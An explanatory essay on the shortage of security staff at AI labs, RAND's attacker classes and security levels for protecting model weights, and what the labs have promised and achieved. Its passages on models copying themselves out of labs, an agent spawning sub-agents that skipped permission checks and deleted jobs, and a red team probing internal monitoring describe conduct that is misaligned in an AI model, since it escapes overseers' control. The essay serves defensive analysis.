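# The shortage of information security people at AI labs since Akash Wasil's 2023 post

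## What Wasil asked for in 2023

Information security protects data and systems from theft, alteration and misuse through technical, physical and personnel measures. Every large company needs some of it, but AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have an extra reason, because anyone who steals an advanced model can use it in ways its makers would have refused to allow. From about 2019, a small group of researchers and funders worried about catastrophic risks from AI argued that too few people were able and willing to do this work.

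In March 2023, Akash Wasil included the shortage in a list posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their careers and money. Wasil was new to AI governance, the field that deals with the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. TechCongress' profile *Akash Wasil* describes earlier doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania on technology for mental health. In the dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, Wasil recalled having done little policy work before starting governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in March 2023.

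Wasil based the list on a few weeks of one-to-one conversations with AI governance professionals, asking them which areas mattered most and where each had a talent gap, meaning a kind of work with too few capable people. Wasil said that the method was not rigorous and the list was not comprehensive. Wasil had left some topics out on purpose and suspected that the list gave too much weight to personal favourites. The five areas listed were tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, governance of computing power, security, policies on publishing research and sharing models, and communication about extinction risk from AI.

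### The security entry

Wasil's short entry on security gives a paragraph of reasons and lists two kinds of people wanted and four links. The first reason is that AI labs hold valuable information that adversaries might try to get. Wasil also says that AI systems may become good enough to help people hack, and may eventually hack without human direction.

These concerns require different work from a security team. Companies have long guarded their secrets against spies, and an existing profession trains people to do it. AI-assisted hacking would give the team more attackers to deal with, and more skilled ones. A model that hacked on its own would make the lab's own product a possible intruder that starts inside the network, and nobody in 2023 had long experience of defending against that.

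Wasil also wanted security people because they tend to have a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could deliberately make a system fail. Wasil thought this habit would help with many decisions at a lab, including ones that have little to do with passwords or servers, and hoped it would spread through the labs' culture.

Wasil first asked for professionals with a background in information security, cryptography or a similar field. Wasil also wanted generalists willing to retrain, but the evidence for this need was thin. One unnamed security professional, whose judgement Wasil trusted, had asked for introductions to anyone who cared about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and might want to learn security. To Wasil, the area seemed very neglected. For work on publication policies, Wasil wanted people from fields, such as cybersecurity,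 that often handle research with both helpful and harmful uses.

Wasil gave no headcount for the gap and set no target for how secure a lab should be, so anyone judging whether the labs have met the request needs measures from elsewhere. The entry uses the broad phrase "valuable information" and does not mention model weights, on which much of the later work concentrates. The phrase covers weights as well as algorithmic insights, which are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better.

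### Model weights and why their theft matters

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and the finished weights hold the model's abilities. Training a leading model takes vast amounts of computing power, money and skilled labour, but a thief can steal the result by copying files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it.

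One of the pieces Wasil linked, Holden Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Cold Takes, February 2023), singles out model weights. Karnofsky loosely compared weights to source code and thought they could be very dangerous on their own. He thought protecting them well enough could take measures far beyond what a company would normally aim for.

A thief can also strip out a model's safety training. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests by further adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might misuse AI, described a test of this in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Palisade took Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and removed its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Meta had released the weights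 for download, and Ladish granted that the model was not very capable. But the procedure starts with having the weights, as a thief would.

Ladish also worried that a government or rival that stole a model would not keep up the lab's precautions, because it would probably be in a hurry. A lab that does not fully trust its own system can run it slowly and watch it closely. *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that rogue states might gain powerful destructive capabilities by stealing models.

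Stolen weights are of limited use to a thief, who still needs the chips to run them and can't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone. A lab could therefore secure its weights perfectly and still lose much of what Wasil called valuable information, through an engineer's laptop or a conversation.

### Where the argument came from

The call for security recruits is older than the focus on weights. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two staff members of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI-related "intellectual property" in general. They expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. They thought malicious or careless people might steal a transformative system and be the first to deploy it. They also thought theft could worsen a race between projects, pushing them to deploy in haste with too little time left for safety research.

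Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that their employer, Open Philanthropy, had been looking since February 2018 for one full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and had still found nobody. Senior people in security told them it was a seller's market. Good candidates could choose among jobs that involved running large teams and paid six or seven figures, while Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual role with less prestige and no standard job title. It also knew too little about security to judge applicants with confidence, and was wary of telling a stranger about its grantees' weak points.

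Zabel and Muehlhauser supplied the numbers that Wasil's entry lacks. They estimated that in 2019 there was demand for about 3 to 15 security specialists in roles devoted to global catastrophic risks, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much worse. These figures are a poor measure of what the labs need today, because they include biosecurity roles and leave out the ordinary security staff that any large technology company employs, such as engineers who protect customer accounts.

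They proposed that people who already cared about these risks learn information security, perhaps at Google or in a government agency such as the NSA, and then move to AI labs. At least one reader acted on this, writing in the comments that they had applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

Three years later, Ladish and Heim (2022) took up the case in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, concentrating on how hard the job would be. Ladish was then one of two part-time members of the security team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Lennart Heim worked on AI governance. They judged that keeping ordinary cybercriminals out of an AI project would be difficult but not extraordinarily so, while keeping out a capable state would take an "extraordinary" effort.

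Part of their reason was the attack surface, meaning all the places where an intruder might get in. The paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 31 authors, each presumably with a laptop and some access to the models. The work also relied on cloud servers, outside software libraries and an operating system with more than 20 million lines of code in its core alone. Attackers could also trick or impersonate staff. Ladish and Heim pointed to Pegasus, a tool from the Israeli company NSO Group that took over iPhones without the owner clicking on anything and cost its government customers millions of dollars. They also cited the 2020 hijacking of celebrities' Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers who had talked employees out of their credentials. Cheap attacks were still succeeding against large companies, so much of the early work would be basic, such as keeping devices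 updated and requiring strong login checks.

Some readers thought the harder goal was out of reach. One commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, said truly secure infrastructure would involve hardware designed and made in-house, software mathematically proven correct, and controls that prevent any individual from changing anything alone. The commenter doubted that AI developers could hold off hostile states, because security takes money and time and a less careful competitor would get ahead. Another objected that very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. That may well have been true of ideas in 2022, when researchers were largely publishing them anyway, but the objection has less force for model weights that a company keeps private. Someone replying to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Ladish and Heim left the matter open, calling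 it an "untested hypothesis" that someone ought to test.

The same few people appear throughout this literature. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish for comments, Ladish and Heim thanked Muehlhauser, and Wasil thanked Ladish and Heim for feedback on sections of the 2023 post. Wasil's entry is therefore only weak independent evidence of a shortage. The failed search is better evidence, though it was for a single job at a funder, not at a lab.

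Wasil's interest in mindset comes from a separate source, writing about how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Wasil linked a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, most likely *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), which Ladish and Heim also cite. The post is a dialogue whose main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief reading the file, and so encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and a clever intruder may get it to do so. Someone with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can use to check a guess but that cannot practically be reversed. Security then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

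The other piece on mindset, *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), is by a pseudonymous security professional who had worked in both attack and defence since 2000. It recommends having developers think up at least three ways to abuse every new feature. In elspood's experience, most software engineers never really adopted the mindset, but one or two "champions" on a team made adoption much more likely. The best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation produced was how far its leaders backed security with incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a flaw as closed without fixing it. elspood was drawing lessons for designing safe AI and said little about guarding a lab's secrets, but the observation about leadership bears directly on what new security staff can achieve.

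Together, Wasil's sources raise doubts about both groups he hoped to recruit. Yudkowsky, elspood, Ladish and Heim all found the security mindset hard to teach, which counts against turning generalists into security experts quickly. Karnofsky rejected the idea that labs could solve their key security problems just by hiring from the existing industry. Like Wasil, he would accept people without expertise, provided that they were willing to start in junior security jobs, probably outside AI. In April 2023, a month after Wasil's post, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* brought similar advice to a larger audience, and warned that entrants would need at least some aptitude for technical work.

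### Two tests

Job titles, team sizes and training programmes can help show whether more information security people have joined AI labs since 2023, but only alongside evidence of what the new staff do and whether they include the specialists Zabel and Muehlhauser could not find.

The number of security staff at a lab doesn't show whether its information is safe from those who want it. A team may triple while its attackers improve faster, or while the company's leaders overrule it whenever security would slow a product down. In a 2024 talk, Ladish was delighted at how many people had joined the field but warned that the companies were still not on track. Any claim that the information is safe also has to specify the attacker, because defences that stop a gang of teenagers may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

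## How RAND measures the security of model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US nonprofit research organisation RAND offered a way to specify the attacker. A team led by Sella Nevo sorted attackers into five classes, listed the routes by which they could steal a model's weights, estimated which class could use which route, and described five matching levels of defence. The team had issued an interim version in 2023.

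The evidence comes mostly from interviews with 32 people (31 by the count in the report's conclusion): six national security officials, six experts from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats, the risk of theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. The team also searched for real cases and held workshops with experts. Lennart Heim and Holden Karnofsky, who had previously argued for better lab security, helped with reviewing and strategy, but the interviews reached well beyond that small circle of advocates. People employed by the companies that would have to pay for the defences also had a large say.

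### Attackers and their routes

RAND grades each attack by its operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The grade describes the operation rather than the group behind it, so a half-hearted attempt by a skilled gang may count as OC2.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
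| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

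The budgets don't include what the attacker already has, such as the hacking tools and the access to telephone and internet networks that a state may have spent decades building. RAND thinks the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Insiders are hard to place in the table because a disgruntled senior researcher may have no budget. RAND puts them in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate.

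The report lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Four involve running unauthorised code, often through a software flaw. Some of these flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Eleven, in three categories, involve stealing login details, exploiting faults in the access control system, or bypassing that system. Five are specific to AI, such as tampering with the software that researchers use to build models. Three concern protected networks and signals, and include bugging and reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Seven are physical, the most extreme being a military takeover of the building. Three go through suppliers. Five target people, with methods such as bribery and extortion.

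Many of these attacks are cheap or mundane. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began on an employee's personal computer, where the attacker exploited a flaw in a media program. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

Experts then scored each route for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and a 5 means more than 80%. Tricking staff into helping scores 3 even for amateurs (OC1). Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, and 4 for OC3. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

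RAND uses these scores to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a route of attack starts at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route. Protection against bribery therefore starts at the third level, and protection against planted employees starts at the fourth. The team then adjusted each level's list of defences over several rounds of consultation.

### The five levels

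RAND defines each security level, from SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The last column of this table is an inference from the measures and does not come from RAND.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Specialists who would build them (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Encryption of the weights, logins that need more than a password, access logs, prompt software updates | An IT administrator or a single security engineer |
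| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, practice phishing attacks on staff, a response team on call at all hours | Engineers who secure company networks and accounts, incident responders, outside testers |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on copying even by authorised staff, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks, elite outside teams that attack the lab to test it | Engineers who can rebuild research software around restricted access, insider-threat investigators, professional attackers |
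| SL4 | OC4: most standard state operations | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights while in use, vetting of investors | Hardware security engineers, zero-day researchers, people who have worked for or against state hacking teams |
| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority state operations | An isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof devices, armed guards, no lone access, mathematical verification of key hardware | Chip designers, formal verification experts, builders of facilities for classified work |

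From SL3 upwards, RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The number rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have many zero-days and can expect to break several layers.

The benchmarks include the kind of staffing figures that Wasil left out. At SL1 the security team may be one person. At SL3 it should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and at least one of them should have hands-on experience of state-level hacking. At SL4 the team should have about 100 people or more. At least ten of them should have that experience, and a significant number should be able to find important zero-days themselves.

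A company with more than 2,000 employees would already need over 100 security staff under the 5% rule for SL3. For a company of that size, moving to SL4 mainly means hiring people who are harder to find. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the security team can also veto product and network decisions that would weaken security, even commercially important ones. The security mindset that Wasil hoped would spread through the labs is part of SL2, where managers should publicly support it.

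### A worked example: capping outgoing data

RAND says that at SL3, even authorised staff should work with the weights only in ways that make copying hard. One option is to let researchers run any code on a protected server but strictly limit how much data can come out. At SL4, hardware limits the flow of data over every connection out of the place where the weights are kept. A low-capacity cable could enforce this limit.

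A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, an intruder could copy it in about 4.4 hours. If the lab caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days. That gives the defenders much longer to notice, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

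The cap is weaker than it looks, because an attacker doesn't need the whole file. Models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, so RAND advises labs to assume that an attacker will copy only that much. That copy would be 500 gigabytes and take 50 days to steal. Part of a model may also be useful on its own, so RAND suggests assuming that an attacker needs at most a tenth of the full file, which is 200 gigabytes and would take 20 days.

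RAND's own example of an SL4 limit is much tighter, at 5% of the weights' size per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 270 megabytes a day. At that rate, even the 200-gigabyte version would take two years to transfer.

A daily cap on data leaving a server only slows theft, so someone still has to notice it. The cap doesn't stop a person from walking out with a disk, or protect a second copy of the weights on a server with no cap. An intruder can also use the model where it is. Small secrets, such as the model's design or a page of training code, fit easily within one day's limit.

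The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Much depends on what data has to leave. Ten gigabytes of text holds roughly two billion words or word fragments, but researchers who study a model's internal workings may need far more data than that.

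### What SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It did not think existing products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It proposed a completely isolated network for training and some kinds of research. No more than 50 gigabytes could leave the network each month, and several people would have to approve each transfer.

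Models that serve customers need some connection to the outside world. RAND suggested putting their weights in sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release it. Similar devices, called hardware security modules, already guard the secret keys that computers rely on to check that a website is genuine. RAND knew of no version for AI models and left open many questions about how one would work, including how the devices would share weights across many chips. It expected companies to need help from the national security agencies.

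The SL5 Task Force, part of the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, took up the problem in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it. In a talk that May, *Security* (2025), Thiergart described a group of around 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026 its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from AI labs. The Task Force wants any lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even that may come late. According to the Institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the present path AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

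The group's first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), covers only the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US government's standards agency. Training, research and the company's own use of the model would take place on an isolated network in windowless rooms without wireless devices. The weights would sit in still more isolated "enclaves", each within a single building. Nobody could write and run code freely inside an enclave, and hardware would cap how much data could leave it.

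No outside customer could connect to this network. Thiergart and colleagues are considering a lab whose AI is close to doing all its AI research, and they expect such a lab to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Excluding customers avoids RAND's unsolved problem of serving them from sealed devices, but it won't suit a company that depends on selling access to its best model.

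The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government powers, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states. Current AI chips are also not secure enough, and changing their design takes years. The draft notes that a model might try to copy itself out of the lab, which is close to Wasil's worry about AI that hacks without human direction. Many of the same defences would help, but the draft does not yet include measures specifically for that threat.

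Others want the government to take the lead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies.

### How far to trust a level

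RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop, but an assessor mostly sees equipment and procedures. The benchmarks are experts' estimates of the minimum needed to stop those attackers, and RAND says they are not a standard for certifying companies. It is hard to check whether a lab can stop them, because a lab with no known thefts may have had some it didn't detect. Skilled state hackers often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

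The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only slightly over SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL3 therefore has a firmer basis than a claim to have reached SL4. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. At SL3, RAND sets different limits for different kinds of access, allowing up to 100 people to run code with capped output but only 20 to make copies.

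A lab is also only as secure as the easiest way to steal its weights. Strong defences against hackers do not make up for weak ones against bribery, and an attacker can get around both by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Any single rating of a whole company therefore depends on how well the assessors searched for its weakest point. This applies to the Financial Times report, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, that both companies are at or just below SL3.

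The attacker classes may also be going out of date. RAND defined them by people, time and money in 2024, when hacking still took a lot of skilled labour. Nevo now expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If one person with AI tools can do what once took ten professionals, an attacker with an OC2 budget could have OC3 skill, and a lab that implemented every SL2 measure would no longer be safe from the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

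### Abilities that leave by other routes

RAND's 2024 report covers only model weights. In July 2026, RAND published a sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, for which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Most were already in the 2024 report, but six were new, including former employees, glances at a screen, and conversations designed to draw information out of someone. The sequel has its own five security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

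The central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people or machines hold a complete insight. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are small enough to pass on in a phone call. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who let information slip at a conference or a party. At the top two security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, protection could mean isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, which would change researchers' personal lives as well as their work.

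Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen insight takes chips, data and engineers to apply, but it can be used in one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several tests with reportedly about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit this partly to better methods. But DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example doesn't involve stolen methods, but it suggests how much good methods help a company with fewer chips.

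In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. The new model gains some of the first one's abilities without the developer needing its weights or the methods used to build it. RAND counted this among its 38 attack routes, and at SL3 it recommends watching for suspicious patterns of questions and blocking the accounts behind them. But it regarded defences specific to AI as less reliable than most of the others, and the experts were very unsure how well such attacks would work.

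A cap on outgoing data barely affects distillation. A million answers of 4,000 characters each come to about 4 gigabytes, less than half a day's allowance in the example above. The company also sells these answers, so it cannot block them all without closing the business.

The value of weight security therefore depends on the thief. A terrorist group that could never train an advanced model gains little from a better training method, and distillation would still require it to train a model of its own. The finished weights are by far the most useful thing for it to steal, so securing them removes most of the danger. A state with its own AI companies can use the weights, the training method and distillation, so strong weight security would slow it down less. Weight security is worth more against such a state when a lab keeps its best model for internal use, because outsiders then have no answers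 to train on.

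## What AI companies have promised and what they have reached

Most of the leading AI companies now publish a frontier safety policy, a statement of which AI capabilities require which safeguards. The policies differ in which thieves the companies commit to stopping.

### The policies compared

Google DeepMind makes the most direct use of RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could greatly help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The first version, from May 2024, described several grades of protection but did not match them to capabilities.

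The levels are still only recommendations, and Google adds that some safeguards are much less effective unless other developers adopt them too. SL2 looks low for a model that helps with biological weapons, because RAND counts terrorist groups among its OC3 attackers, and SL2 defences are not meant to stop OC3 attackers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself. It lists types of control, such as layered defences, tight access and regular outside audits, but doesn't specify what class of attacker they must stop. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the next level, "Critical", and promised to halt development of any model at that level until it had written one. The same version added an exception allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements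 if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about models that companies run only internally, says OpenAI is unusual in accepting in its policy that these models may need more security than the ones it offers to the public. The essay argues that internal models should meet at least RAND's SL4, a standard that would stop OC4 attackers.

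xAI, which makes the Grok models, stated its aim more briefly in August 2025. It wanted security good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That is close to the purpose of SL3, though xAI gave no RAND level.

| Company and policy | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered | RAND level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Most non-state attackers, but not states that target the company or insiders with access to systems that handle the weights | ASL-3 is not defined by one | Mainly Anthropic itself, with outside reviews of parts of its risk reports |
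| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Serious help with biological or cyber attacks, or with AI research | Those matched to the RAND level | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Google's own governance bodies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No class named | None | An internal safety group, with outside audits of security controls |

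### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic has revised its policy several times. In the first version, from September 2023, it said models at ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, should be protected well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. ASL-3 also includes safeguards against misuse by customers. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

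Version 3 of the policy followed in February 2026. Earlier versions had defined ASL-3 by both goals and lists of required controls. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic says it found the lists "overly rigid" and dropped them. The remaining goal is that weights be highly protected against most attackers. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days, and "sophisticated insiders".

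Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A junior engineer with the right permissions would therefore count, even without a spy's training. ASL-3 still covers theft by other staff, but not by the people best placed to take the weights. Some of those people may not work for Anthropic, since Claude also runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

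RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. Despite the similar names, a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic lists ten notable controls. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, though the public list doesn't specify the limit. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, and employees' devices run only approved software. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the company's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the login details are genuine. Several of these controls resemble RAND's SL3 measures.

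Anthropic has also loosened its promises for more capable models. Its 2025 policies required protection against state-level thieves for any model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Its current policy recommends a similar standard for the whole industry, under which stolen weights would add no significant risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders had high levels of access. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions when the theft of its strongest unreleased model would be "extremely bad".

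### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic sets out its plans for improvement in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it updates as targets fall due. Its main security target is to harden its internal systems broadly by 1 July 2027. It has a list of improvements and aims to make "a strong majority" of them. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms it runs on, because it is building more data centres of its own.

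Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met this target. The company has removed some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, although all full-time employees can read the complete version. The target also isn't tied to a RAND level, so even if Anthropic met it completely, the public could not infer which attackers the company could stop.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the hardening isn't due until the middle of that year. Anthropic could therefore have a model that can do such research, the kind a rival state would most want to steal, before the hardening is done.

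The roadmap separately covers more extreme measures. In April 2026 Anthropic began work on a mock research environment with very strict security, including isolation from outside networks, which RAND considers necessary for SL5. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free people and resources for the general hardening. It also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

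By 19 October Anthropic had prototyped its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in isolated test environments to find out how much these environments would slow people down. It did not build the matching physical protections. Anthropic has begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

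This is progress on the question of how much strict security would hamper legitimate work, which RAND's experts argued about without much data. But it isn't an isolated network in daily use, and SL5 requires much more than that. Anthropic also did not withdraw its doubt about the timetable.

The second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all model output that passes through its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Such checks could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model, but they would do little to stop someone from copying one.

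### What the evidence shows

The first public estimates of companies' security levels were rough. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish offered a personal guess that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

The Washington Times (2024) reported a more worrying anecdote from Gladstone AI, a firm that had spoken to people inside the labs. A security official at one lab reportedly told a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The newspaper got the story third-hand. If it is accurate, the official assumed that a spy agency would not keep stolen work secret.

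The Financial Times revealed on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has looked into security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She called that well below what it would take to keep out a state as capable as China.

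Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and expert help from the government.

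Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. The objection is fair, because outside assessors can miss defences that a company keeps secret. They can also miss weaknesses, so the true rating could as easily be lower as higher.

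Anthropic's own statements agree with the reviews. In the *Risk Report* of August 2026, it again put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days out of scope. It added that no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of stopping them, though Faisal notes that Anthropic says it is investing heavily to get there. Because Anthropic doesn't claim to stop its own privileged insiders, it is not claiming all of SL3. This makes "at or just below" believable for Anthropic even without the unnamed sources. OpenAI's policy names no class of attacker, so it can't be used for the same check.

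A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), goes through the section on weights in more detail. Anthropic lists ten controls there too, but it has blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which. It expects protecting the weights to get harder because its computing power is spread over more providers, some with less mature security, and because attackers' skills are improving faster than its defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to copy a model by distillation or to use one without proper checks.

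The same report describes failures in which existing controls did not apply. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed the deletions and thinks the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. In another, contractors at outside data firms obtained a key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks. They did not get access to any model weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

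In September 2026, OpenAI was publicly embarrassed by news that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into the company with help from Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), this was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. The case fits Nevo's expectation that AI will make small teams of attackers more capable, although breaking into a company is not the same as stealing its model weights.

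Outside checks on all this are still limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report, but only the part about models acting against their makers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

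In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

### What the law adds

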